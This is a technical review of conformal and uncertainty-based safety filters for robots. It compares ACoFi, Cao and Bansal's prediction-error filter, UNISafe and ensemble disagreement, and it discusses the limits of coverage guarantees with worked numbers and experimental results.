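In one experiment, Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of share prices with a target coverage of 90%. For Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed miss rate led to coverage far below the target, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed within the variation expected from chance. They picked the four shares in their main comparison because the fixed method clearly failed on them, though the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined. The adaptive method's success also depended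 on the score, as coverage varied much more when they did not divide the error by the predicted volatility.

This guarantee is weaker than that of split conformal prediction because it covers only the average over time. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) points out that a method can meet it while ignoring the data, by predicting "anything" for 80% of the steps and "nothing" for the other 20%. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that, for a related update that adjusts the threshold directly, coverage at single steps can keep swinging between almost 0 and almost 1 forever. Researchers accept the weaker guarantee because, as *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes, a guarantee for each step requires assumptions about the data stream.

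### Adjusting decisions instead of sets

A robot that widens its prediction set for every badly predicted pedestrian will also make room for pedestrians who are nowhere near its path. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore adjust the decision directly. Their controller has one setting c, where a larger c means a more aggressive decision, and each decision leads to a loss between 0 and 1:

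c(t+1) = c(t) + η · (target loss − loss(t))

The step size here is η. The same summation bounds the average loss, provided that c cannot fall without limit. For prediction sets this is automatic, since a set can always grow to include everything. A robot has no such universal way out. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore assume that the decisions are "eventually safe", meaning that there is a cautious setting c_safe and a number of steps K such that K steps at or below c_safe keep the average loss within the target. K allows for a robot that needs several steps to brake. If c starts no more than η below c_safe, then after t steps, with t at least K,

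average loss ≤ target loss + ((c(1) − c_safe)/η + K) / t

One test of the idea used a recorded scene of a busy crossing, where a simulated robot had to reach the far side. A planner that steered around adaptive conformal sets took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at all three step sizes. Sometimes the sets grew too slowly for the robot to swerve in time. At other times they grew so large that no path remained, and pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. The decision-based controller took 16 to 20 seconds and avoided collisions at three of its four step sizes.

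The comparison uses one scene with one start and one goal, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it measures performance. It also shows that a controller can meet an average target and still collide. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person, and the run that collided averaged 3.3 metres.

An average suits a factory robot better, because one dropped item more or less does not matter. When Lekeufack and colleagues let the controller set the speed of a simulated conveyor belt, it kept failed grasps within the permitted 5%. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) combines the same theory with control barrier functions to keep several robots apart.

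### ACoFi and the value function's own errors

The robot at the crossing could see where each pedestrian went. A latent safety filter has no such outcome to compare with its prediction, because nobody can observe the safety value of a state. Huriot and colleagues solve this problem in their method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), by computing the value twice. Before the robot acts, a network predicts Q(z, a), the safety value of taking action a in latent state z. After the robot has moved, the encoder supplies the new latent state z′, and the filter computes

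R = (1 − γ) · l(z) + γ · min{ l(z), V(z′) }

score = max{ Q(z, a) − R, 0 }

R is the value that the safety Bellman equation assigns to the action once the next state is known. Only overestimates of safety raise the score. The margin q is the (1 − α(t)) quantile of the scores so far, and a score above q counts as an error.

The filter executes the task policy's action a only if

Q(z, a) ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ) · l(z)

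and otherwise uses the backup policy. With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and a present margin l(z) of 2, the threshold is 0.14 when q = 0. If overestimates have pushed q up to 1.5, it is 1.64. The added terms turn a bound on Q into one on the next state. If Q overestimates R by at most q, then V(z′) is at least (Q(z, a) − q − (1 − γ) · l(z))/γ, and the test keeps this lower bound at or above ε.

Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the lower bound holds in at least a fraction 1 − α of steps. The task policy's actions therefore lead to a value below ε in at most a fraction α of steps. They call this a soft safety guarantee. With α = 0.2, it allows up to one such step in five.

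The average also lets accurate stretches offset inaccurate ones. A score of zero never counts as an error, even when q is zero. Unless an implementation caps the working rate, 500 steps without an overestimate would raise it from 0.2 to 5.2. The margin could then rise above zero only after more than a hundred consecutive overestimates, and the theorem would still hold.

In Dubins car runs of about 600 steps, the average number of unsafe steps was 1.2 with a fixed threshold and 0 with ACoFi. When both speed and steering varied at random, the averages were 3.4 and 2.4. The car reached all its goals with either filter, but ACoFi used the backup policy more often, for 22 steps instead of 10 under normal conditions.

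The second test was CarGoal, in which a simulated car uses camera images to drive to a series of goals among fixed obstacles and movable cubes. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps with backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
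| ACoFi, α = 0.3 | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At α = 0.1, unsafe steps fell from 140.1 with the fixed filter to 19.9 with ACoFi, while goals reached fell from 1.16 to 0.80. Both filters made the car far less useful than it was without one. With the same ε, ACoFi's threshold is at least as strict as the fixed one whenever l(z) is at least ε, which could make it intervene more often. But at α = 0.4, ACoFi used the backup policy less than the fixed filter did and still had less than a third as many unsafe steps, so its interventions must have come at better moments.

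The theorem doesn't explain the size of the improvement, because at α = 0.2 it would have allowed about 200 unsafe steps and there were 36. More importantly, "unsafe" in both tests means that the learned value function gave the state a low value, so the figures do not count collisions. A dangerous state that the value function wrongly rates as safe does not appear in the table. The opposite error is also possible, because the car may still be able to recover from a state with a negative value, as Huriot and colleagues note.

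### Measuring the world model's error

Cao and Bansal object that ACoFi's score compares the value function with itself. If the network learned its values inside a faulty world model, Q and R can contain the same mistake, and the score stays near zero. They propose comparing the world model with the camera instead. At each step, the world model has predicted a latent state ẑ, and the encoder infers the actual latent state z from the new observation. The score is the distance between them:

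e = ‖z − ẑ‖

The filter uses these errors as follows:

1. Add the latest error to the record, update α(t) and compute the corresponding quantile q of all recorded errors.
2. Predict the next latent state for the task policy's action.
3. Draw a ball around that prediction with radius q or q_max, whichever is smaller.
4. Search the ball for the latent state with the lowest safety value.
5. Execute the action if this lowest value exceeds the switching threshold, and otherwise use the backup policy.

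Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the predicted state has a value of 0.6. A plain latent safety filter accepts the action. Cao and Bansal's filter rejects it if recent errors have made the ball large enough to contain a state with a value of 0.1. The filter searches the ball for the lowest value using gradient descent, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it, so it may miss the true minimum.

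The cap q_max is needed because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to any physical situation, and a filter that guarded against all of them would never let the robot move. Cao and Bansal set the cap before deployment, using the same two-level calibration that UNISafe uses for its disagreement threshold. It allows a share α_traj of exceptions within a trajectory and a share α_cal across trajectories.

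Their Theorem 1 combines the cap with the adaptive rule:

- By the long-run bound, the error exceeds q in at most a share α + r of the steps, where r is the bound on the deviation derived earlier.
- By the calibration, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, it exceeds q_max in at most a share α_traj of the steps.
- An error larger than the radius must exceed q or q_max, so with the same probability this happens in at most a share α + α_traj + r of the steps.

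In the simulation, α was 0.2, α_traj 0.1 and α_cal 0.05. With probability at least 95%, the fraction of steps in which the true latent state lies outside the ball is therefore at most 30% + 17/T, where T is the number of steps. On the real robot, α_traj and α_cal were both 0.25, so the limit is 45% + 17/T, with probability at least 75%. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, this limit is about 56%. The theorem also requires new trajectories to be exchangeable with the calibration ones. A change in the environment breaks that condition, and the errors may then exceed the cap, which cannot increase to match them.

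So the case for the method rests on the experiments. In the first, the Dubins car entered the slippery patch at step 10 and travelled further per step than the world model predicted. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the collision because its networks made the same wrong prediction. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps, so its threshold did not adapt, and the car also hit the obstacle. With the method, the ball grew because the prediction error rose as soon as the car reached the patch. The lowest value inside the ball fell, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

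A latent prediction error reveals only what the encoder preserves. In a maze test by Mootz and colleagues, the images given to a world model's encoder clearly showed a block in a ball's way, but moving the block hardly changed the latent state. They proved that a filter can't recover what its encoder discards, and the proof also covers filters that monitor model error.

### The robot arm in simulation and on hardware

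In Cao and Bansal's second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories, 1,286 of them failures, and compared their filter with the plain latent safety filter, UNISafe and ACoFi. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a similar success rate.

They then introduced two kinds of mismatch. In one, they halved or doubled the time step of the world model, so that it predicted too little or too much movement. In the other, they gave it camera images that were two or four steps old. Their filter had the highest success rate under these mismatches and failed far less often than the plain filter or ACoFi. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often left the task unfinished. Its networks disagreed so often in this more complex scene that the filter kept handing control to the backup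 policy, and the arm stalled.

Which filter did better depends on how much an unfinished task matters. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs incomplete under the shifts, which they defend by saying that a failure is irreversible while an incomplete run leaves everything intact. By that standard, UNISafe's result under the shifts is better. Cao and Bansal's filter is better when the robot also has to finish its task. The choice of shifts also favours their filter, because both shifts create a gap between predicted and observed latent states, which is what it measures.

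On hardware, the arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each of three conditions, Cao and Bansal used 20 recorded movements that had failed and 20 that had succeeded. They replayed each movement with each of the four filters, for 480 runs in all, and counted the failures each filter prevented and the successes it left undisturbed.

| Condition | Failures prevented |
|---|---|
| Same kind of movements as in training | Many with all four filters |
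| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the pan | Many with Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe, few with the others |
| Camera images ten steps old | Most with Cao and Bansal's filter, at least 50% fewer with each of the others |

The condition with old images is the most informative. The images no longer matched the arm's movements, but they still looked like the training data, so UNISafe's networks would not be expected to disagree. Replays favour UNISafe in one respect, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge, because a recorded movement always continues and the arm cannot stall as it did in simulation. Their own filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the robot's limit of 67.

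### Errors that come too late

Adaptive conformal inference widens the margin only after an error, and some errors, such as letting a tomato fall out of the pan, can't be undone. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) raises the same concern about long-run guarantees in general, which can permit a miss before anyone can correct it.

Part of the answer is that an error in this method is a wrong prediction, not an accident. The car on the slippery patch was still some distance from the obstacle when the first errors appeared. Such errors are a useful warning if they appear while the car can still avoid the obstacle. If the patch had begun right next to the obstacle, the first error would have come too late.

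Cao and Bansal also start with the ball at its full calibrated radius and let it shrink only as evidence accumulates. ACoFi instead starts with a margin of zero, and Huriot and colleagues advise choosing a first action that is known to be safe. They add that a filter can carry its scores from one task to the next. Early tasks then calibrate the filter for later ones, but only if the robot survives the early tasks.

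A cautious start protects the robot only at the beginning of a run. Suppose Cao and Bansal's filter has recorded 200 small errors, its working rate is 0.2, and every prediction from now on is badly wrong. After four large errors, the working rate is 0.04, but the threshold still falls among the small errors because the large ones make up only 2% of the record. The fifth large error brings the rate to 0, and the radius jumps to its cap. At 15 steps per second, the filter takes a third of a second to react. The replays with the jerked tomato suggest that it often reacts in time, but Cao and Bansal concede that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

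Raising λ to 0.25 would remove this delay, since a single error would then lower the working rate from 0.2 to 0. But even when the world model is accurate, the rule shrinks the ball until, over the long run, about 20% of predictions fall outside it. With λ this large, many of these routine errors would also push the filter to maximum caution.

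## Does the uncertainty score rise where the predictor is wrong?

Cao and Bansal's filter becomes more cautious only after it has observed an error. Ensemble disagreement can be computed before the robot moves, so it could warn earlier, but only if the networks disagree where their predictions are wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested this on the type of world model that Cao and Bansal use. Disagreement was high when a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, but it then quickly fell to the level of familiar states while the prediction error kept growing.

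### Fifty steps of imagination

The world model came from Dreamer, a reinforcement learning agent that learns its policy from trajectories predicted by its world model. Berger and colleagues trained the world model on camera images from four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a walker and a one-legged hopper move forward. They trained five models per task and tried both continuous and categorical latent states, which gave similar results. As in UNISafe, a separate ensemble of five networks predicted the next latent state, and the divergence between their predictions was the uncertainty score.

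Latent values have no physical units, so the team also trained a decoder to convert latent states into the positions of the body's parts. For each trained model, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, then used the model to predict 50 steps from each state, ten times. They ran the same actions in the simulator and measured the average distance between the predicted and actual positions.

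The position error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low throughout from familiar starts, while from unfamiliar starts it began high and soon dropped to the same low level. In a comparison where the model received a new image at every step, the error stayed small from familiar starts and shrank from unfamiliar ones. These runs used the same decoder, so a poor decoder is unlikely to explain the growing error.

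Berger and colleagues attribute the drop to an attractor, meaning that imagined paths drift towards latent states that were common in training. Two-dimensional plots of the latent states show paths from unfamiliar starts joining the main routes of the training data. In contrast, when an ensemble predicted a similar cheetah's joint positions and speeds directly, without images, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so the error was easy to notice. They present the attractor as an observation rather than a definitive finding, because it rests on visual inspection of the best model for each task. The two cheetah models differ in both input and architecture, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

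Even with a perfect model, disagreement should fall somewhat, because the policy has learned to recover from awkward positions and the unfamiliar starts were the most extreme ones available. But the position error grew at the same time, which is worrying because it means the imagined recovery did not match the real one. The experiment also can't show how often all five networks are wrong from the first step, because the unfamiliar states were chosen for their high disagreement.

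The imagined paths also systematically overestimated the reward. Berger and colleagues suggest this happens because the familiar states are often ones where the trained agent does well. A safety value function learned from such paths could be too optimistic for the same reason, although they did not test one.

UNISafe can still catch a path that starts with high disagreement, because its safety value stays negative even if disagreement later falls. This doesn't help on a path that starts from a familiar state, where error builds up without high disagreement at any single transition. New camera images correct the latent state during operation, but the value function has already learned from the uncorrected paths.

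### Five networks with the same error

Suppose a block slides 5 cm when pushed, and five networks predict 5.95, 5.98, 6.00, 6.02 and 6.05 cm. The predictions lie within 0.1 cm of each other, and each is wrong by about 1 cm. For any set of predictions,

average squared error = (error of the average prediction)² + variance between the predictions

Here the average squared error is 1.0012, with 1 from the shared error and 0.0012 from the variance. Disagreement measures only the variance, about 0.1% of the total. The standard deviation is 0.034 cm, so the true distance lies 29 standard deviations from the average prediction. Adding more networks of the same kind would estimate the variance more precisely but would not reveal the shared error.

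Networks in an ensemble can make the same error for several reasons. They train on the same recordings, and bootstrapping only resamples those, so no network trains on a situation that nobody recorded. They usually share an architecture, which may lead them to extrapolate in the same way. In UNISafe, Seo and colleagues also give every network the same frozen encoder, which produces both the input and the target that the networks learn to predict. If the encoder places an unfamiliar scene among familiar latent states, all the networks receive the same wrong description of it.

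Larger networks may make the problem worse. Kirsch reports in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that epistemic uncertainty often collapses as models become more complex, and proposes that a large model acts as an ensemble of smaller ones. If each of the five networks behaved like an average of four smaller ones with independent random errors, the standard deviation across the five networks' predictions would be half that across the smaller networks' predictions, but the error they share would be the same.

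An error can also persist where data are plentiful, because the network can't represent the true function. A network that outputs a mean and a variance learns a variance that matches its average squared error on the training data. If it always misses by 1 cm, it adds about 1 cm² to its estimate of the noise. The total variance is then large, but UNISafe's score is almost zero because it excludes the aleatoric part. Separating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty helped the robot finish its task more often, but it can hide this kind of error.

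*Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (2025) makes this criticism more generally, arguing that practical methods often leave out biases in the hypothesis space (the set of functions a model can represent), even though these biases are also a lack of knowledge. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies with a proof that the spread of an epistemically calibrated model cannot encode bias, and argues that such a model can still be trusted locally. The papers define bias differently, with the first measuring it from the true probability and the second from an average of model predictions. The reply helps a safety filter only if engineers can check the model's calibration in the situations where they will rely on it, and they have no data for unfamiliar situations.

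### Evidence that errors are predictable

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and held back another ten. They define a hallucination as an output that looks plausible but does not match reality, such as a ball in Pong that jumps back into play after a point.

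Their scores come from a single model instead of an ensemble:

- The round-trip residual turns a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again, and measures how far the result is from the original latent state.
- Flow instability measures how much the prediction changes during the last steps of the process that generates it.
- Inter-seed variance measures how much the prediction changes when that process starts from different random noise.

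Hansen and Wang divide each of the three scores by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise them all. On 9,000 held-out sequences, higher scores went with worse predictions, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude. Berger and colleagues measured something different, so the two results do not conflict.

| | Berger and colleagues | Hansen and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty score | Disagreement among five networks | Three signals from one model |
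| Error | Distance between predicted and actual body positions | Image quality compared with repeating the last frame |
| What they compared | Successive steps of the same prediction | Separate 24-frame sequences from 200 tasks |
| Result | Score falls while error grows | Score is higher for worse sequences |

An uncertainty score can be higher for bad sequences than for good ones and still fall during each bad sequence. Someone deciding which recordings to collect needs the comparison between sequences, but a filter that must choose when to intervene depends more on how the score changes within a sequence.

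The correlation may also be partly due to motion. When almost nothing moves, repeating the last frame is hard to beat, so predictions look bad by this measure, and dividing by motion raises the uncertainty scores. Hansen and Wang also tested how well each score identified predictions no better than the repeated frame, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their three scores reached 0.92 to 0.94, and the amount of motion alone reached 0.93. The scores had a clearer advantage over motion in identifying predictions that ignored the robot's actions, at 0.87 to 0.89 compared with 0.80.

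The ten unseen tasks provide stronger evidence that at least one score rises with unfamiliarity. The base model's round-trip residual averaged 1.3 on ten familiar tasks and 3.9 on the unseen ones, while its image quality fell from 3 decibels above the repeated frame to 12 below. Training the encoder, decoder and transition model on 50 random trajectories per task brought the quality back to 2.7 above and the residual down to 1.2. But a lower score doesn't always mean a better model. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the transition model on the same data, the residual rose from 3.8 to 4.2 even though the predictions improved slightly, from 12.5 decibels below the repeated frame to 11.3 below.

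The retraining results also suggest that much of the error on unseen tasks arose in the encoder and decoder. Hansen and Wang describe a case where the model reconstructed an unfamiliar maze with the agent and goal in the right positions but with the walls of a maze from its training data. This error resembles the attractor, but it occurs before the model predicts any movement. Ensemble members that share this encoder would probably agree on a path through the wrong maze.

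The two teams disagree about the cause of hallucination. Hansen and Wang conclude that it is inherently a matter of data coverage. Berger and colleagues suspect a bias built into latent models of this type, whose encoders are variational autoencoders, and expect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't fix it. They did not test this hypothesis.

### Why researchers trusted disagreement

Confidence in ensembles came largely from work on simpler prediction problems. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, knew of no rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty estimates on shifted data, so they built one for classification. Unlike a classifier, which labels each input separately, a world model feeds every prediction into the next one, so errors can accumulate and later inputs can look more familiar than they should.

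In offline reinforcement learning, researchers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the models in an ensemble disagree. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a precaution against a model that wrongly predicts high rewards in unfamiliar regions. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several such penalties with the model's true error. In a test with the simulated hopper, the ensemble's variance followed the true error most closely. Uncertainty was more strongly correlated with the model's error than with distance from the training data, which is encouraging for a safety filter that has to detect where predictions fail.

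The same paper found that much longer imagined paths, combined with larger penalties, usually improved performance. This approach depends on disagreement staying informative late in a path. Berger and colleagues' results suggest it would be risky in a latent world model, because the penalty would shrink as the path drifted back to familiar states.

### Ranking risky cases above safe ones

The absolute size of the disagreement may not matter. If disagreement is higher for every bad prediction than for every good one, a usable threshold can be chosen from held-out data. UNISafe calibrates its threshold this way, so multiplying every score by ten would also multiply the threshold by ten and leave every decision unchanged.

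Calibration can't correct an uncertainty score that ranks predictions in the wrong order, because it can change the threshold but not the ranking. Suppose the five networks miss by 1 cm with a standard deviation of 0.03 in one situation, and by 0.1 cm with a standard deviation of 0.2 in another. Any threshold on the standard deviation that rejects the first, less accurate prediction also rejects the second.

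Some data support the defence. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined an ensemble that predicts a robot's motion and found that its members disagreed more when error was higher, even with the path and the number of steps ahead held constant. Holding the path constant matters because difficult paths could raise both error and disagreement, which would produce a correlation even if disagreement gave no information about individual moments. Differences between paths accounted for about half of the overall relationship. For predictions one step ahead, the correlation across 20 paths was 0.99, and adjusting for speed and difficulty did not reduce it.

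Uncertainty scores can become much worse at ranking errors away from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five versions of a latent world model trained from different random seeds. The correlation between their disagreement and the prediction error was 0.68 when the actions came from the task policy and 0.03 when the actions were random. If these are rank correlations and score and error followed a joint normal distribution, disagreement would put about a quarter of pairs in the wrong order in the first case and almost half in the second, which is close to chance. In a further test that varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, the ranking got worse as either moved away from the training data.

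This is a serious problem for a safety filter, because the score matters most when an action is unusual. The paper also found that predicted paths moved towards the training data and away from the real paths. That fits the attractor explanation, but the combined test specified in advance did not confirm an attractor. Disagreement combined with a measure of how well the data covered the situation ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

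In one replay from Cao and Bansal's hardware tests, which used outdated camera images, UNISafe's disagreement score ranked the errors over time incorrectly. The prediction error was high throughout and rose sharply as the dustpan tilted, but the score stayed below its threshold, as it had on the slippery patch. A lower threshold might have caught the error but would also make stalling more likely, which was already UNISafe's weakness in the simulated arm task.

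Even if an uncertainty score ranked prediction errors perfectly, it would not rank actions by danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared ensemble disagreement with the true distance to the nearest obstacle in about 50,000 states that a simulated robot visited. The correlation between disagreement and closeness was only 0.11. Disagreement was highest in open areas far from obstacles, where an error in the predicted position would do little harm. This result is evidence against using disagreement alone to measure risk, but it is weaker evidence against UNISafe, which uses its failure classifier to detect known hazards.

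### Missing data or a learned bias

Existing experiments do not show whether errors with low uncertainty scores come from gaps in the data or from a bias that more data would not remove. Hansen and Wang filled a gap in the data and the predictions improved, but they did not examine the low-score errors separately. Berger and colleagues found that errors grew in predictions starting from familiar states, but data may be sparse even for states with low disagreement.

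An experiment in a simulator could separate the two explanations:

1. Find situations in which the error is high and disagreement is low, measuring the error one step after a real image and again after 50 imagined steps.
2. Train one group of models from scratch with many added recordings of those situations. Train a second group with the same number of added recordings from elsewhere.
3. Within each group, give some ensembles a shared encoder and others a separate encoder for each network.
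4. Convert all predictions into body positions, so that models with different encoders can be compared, and measure error and disagreement on new recordings of the original situations.

The second group is necessary because some of the selected errors will have been bad luck, and any retraining would reduce those. If the error disappears only in the first group, the cause was missing data. If it remains in both, the models have a bias that the added data did not correct. Separate encoders help locate that bias. If the networks disagree in those situations once their encoders are separate, the shared encoder had hidden the error. If they still agree, the more likely cause is the architecture or the training method.

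Engineers can fill a gap in the training data with targeted recordings, although recording dangerous situations on a real robot may mean causing some failures. If the predictor is still biased after that, they need a different model, or a filter that compares predictions with measurements the ensemble did not produce.

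## Is a coverage guarantee a safety guarantee?

Split conformal prediction reaches its stated coverage even if the uncertainty score ranks predictions badly, as long as the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. But a filter with 95% coverage can still miss every hazard. If 2% of the situations a robot meets are hazardous, and its predictions are wrong in all of those and right in all the others, the filter's coverage is 98%, which exceeds the 95% target.

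This figure is marginal coverage, the probability of a correct prediction averaged over all situations. Conditional coverage is the probability in one given situation. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

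Such differences also appear in ordinary data. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calibrated a spam classifier on 999 messages for an error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits of the data, the error rate averaged 5.75% overall, but 3.6% for genuine email and 9.1% for spam.

### Why no method can cover every situation

Engineers might instead demand 95% coverage in each situation separately. Building on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, Vovk proves that no method can usefully achieve this without assumptions about the data. The result applies wherever the exact same situation has zero probability of recurring, which is nearly true of camera images. If a method predicts a number and guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in each situation for every data distribution, its interval is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. If it predicts a class, its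 prediction set includes each class with at least that probability. With α = 5%, a filter that accepts an action only after ruling out failure would therefore reject almost any action, safe or not, with probability at least 95%.

The proof compares two worlds that the data cannot tell apart:

1. Suppose that, for some set of situations, a method returns a finite interval with probability above α.
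2. Choose a part of that set so rare that the recorded data almost certainly contain no example of it. With 1,000 recordings and a part that has probability 1 in 100,000, the chance of having no example is 99%.
3. Imagine a second world that differs only in this part, where the outcomes scatter over an enormous range.
4. The recordings look the same in both worlds, so the method returns the same intervals. In the second world, the finite ones nearly always miss, so the miss rate there exceeds α.

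For example, no recorded drive entered the purple rectangle on the Dubins car's course, so the recordings can't show whether the rectangle is safe. A Gaussian process avoids the impossibility result because its prior, together with a bound on the norm, excludes functions that change too abruptly.

Barber and colleagues examined a weaker requirement, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A simple way to meet it is to lower the overall miss rate to α · δ, because missing more than a share α of any such group would by itself push the overall rate above α · δ. With α = 5% and δ = 2%, the overall miss rate has to be 0.1%, which requires at least 999 calibration cases. With exactly 999, the threshold is the largest calibration score.

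Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this. If no two situations are identical, the inputs alone are enough to pick out any set of recorded cases, so "every group" includes the cases whose outcomes happened to be the most extreme. A guarantee for every group therefore has to cover those outcomes too, which requires very wide intervals. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) still treats these results as fundamental limits and aims for a relaxed form of conditional coverage.

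### Calibrating by class or group

Coverage within groups is practical if engineers define the groups in advance. Vovk calibrates each category using only the scores from that category, and the guarantee then holds in each one. In the spam test, this brought the average error rates to 5.10% for email and 5.15% for spam. He advises keeping at least about 100 calibration cases in a typical category.

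Categories can also be based on the outcome. Setting the threshold from recorded hazards alone, as in the example with the 96th smallest score, calibrates hazards separately. The 5% limit then applies to hazards, so a filter that misses all of them no longer satisfies the guarantee. Engineers also do not have to wait for hazards to occur by chance. If 2% of recordings contain a hazard, they would need about 950 random recordings to obtain 19 hazards, but they can stage 19 failures instead if the staged ones resemble those that occur in use.

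The same problem can occur among the hazards. If one hazard in 25 involves a glass object, the filter could miss all of those and still miss only 4% of hazards overall. A separate 5% limit for glass would require at least 19 recorded failures with glass, and someone would have to identify glass as a relevant category beforehand.

When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each sufficiently common group that contains the new situation and use the largest threshold. This works well with a short list of simple groups and plenty of data, but not if the list includes every neighbourhood of similar situations. UNISafe's latent states for the robot arm have 1,536 coordinates. If these varied continuously, no method with 767 or fewer calibration cases could do essentially better than lowering the overall miss rate.

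### One calibration set

Coverage also varies from one calibration set to another, and a robot runs with just one. Suppose the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores. The coverage that results from a particular calibration set then follows a Beta distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

Its mean is k/(n + 1), the probability from the rank argument. The table shows how far the coverage varies around it.

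| Calibration cases | Target coverage | Threshold | Coverage (mean ± one standard deviation) | Share of calibration sets below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 24th smallest | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 35% |
| 30 | 90% | 28th smallest | 0.90 ± 0.05 | 41% |
| 100 | 95% | 96th smallest | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 44% |
| 999 | 95% | 950th smallest | 0.950 ± 0.007 | 48% |

The second row uses the same numbers as UNISafe's Jenga test. With those numbers, about 4% of calibration sets would give coverage below 80%, which means more than twice the intended rate of exceptions. More data make shortfalls smaller but not rare, because the method is designed to meet the target on average, and about half of all calibration sets give coverage below it.

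Vovk shows how to get a guarantee that holds with high probability for the particular calibration set used. To be 95% confident of missing at most 5% of hazards, engineers with 100 recorded hazards would use the 99th smallest score instead of the 96th. The minimum number of recorded hazards rises from 19 to 59. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim for policies that keep changing.

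### Coverage of what?

A filter can have its intended coverage and still crash often. Tabbara and colleagues calibrated five highway filters to the same 6% miss rate on 10,000 states. With that many states, random sampling changes coverage by only about 0.2 percentage points, so under exchangeability all five filters had practically the same coverage. Yet their violation rates ranged from 2% to 22%. A miss meant that a value function overestimated safety by more than its own margin, while a violation was a collision or a departure from the road.

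Other guarantees are even further from physical harm. UNISafe's limits false alarms on familiar transitions, and ACoFi's limits how often the task policy leads to a state with a low learned value. For any such calibrated event,

P(harm) ≤ P(the event fails) + P(harm although the event holds)

Calibration limits only the first term. The second term is zero for a robot that keeps out of the conformal margins around pedestrians, because it can't hit anyone who remains inside them. For a latent safety filter, the second term depends on the encoder, the failure classifier and the value function, and calibrating one score does not measure their combined errors.

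Huriot and colleagues close this gap by assuming that errors in the value function during operation tend to accompany real changes in safety. The assumption is plausible when a car starts to skid and its learned values drop unexpectedly. It fails in the case Cao and Bansal raised, where the value function makes the same mistake before and after the action. Huriot and colleagues also note that when one latent state represents several real situations, its value may not be that of the most dangerous one.

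### The backup policy and the whole run

A guarantee on the filter's decisions does not cover the backup policy. For example, Huriot and colleagues' theorem limits unsafe steps only for actions of the task policy. In the CarGoal test with α = 0.2, the backup policy controlled the car for an average of 424 of 1,000 steps, and the limit did not apply to those steps.

A wider safety margin can enlarge this gap by keeping the backup policy in charge for longer. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming they already have a fallback policy whose risk is within the limit. This assumption is reasonable if the fallback is to stop a conveyor belt or decline to answer a question. A car on a motorway or a robot arm holding a full bag has no such simple option, so someone has to establish the fallback's risk separately.

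Misses also add up over a run. If a filter misses 5% of hazards and a run contains ten, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 50%.

### The case for a stated error rate

Defenders of calibration compare it with the usual alternative, a hand-picked threshold. Tabbara and colleagues object that earlier filters came with no formal guidance for choosing one. Huriot and colleagues add that a fixed threshold is unreliable where training data are sparse, which is also where safety is most in doubt.

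Unlike a bare threshold, such as 0.3 on a learned value, a stated miss rate can be refuted by new data. Suppose engineers calibrate a filter on 100 hazards to miss 5%, then test it on 100 new ones. They should expect about five misses, with a standard deviation of about three, because both the calibration and the test vary by chance. Ten or more misses would occur about 8% of the time even if nothing were wrong. Fifteen or more would occur less than 1% of the time, and would be strong evidence that the new hazards differ from the old ones.

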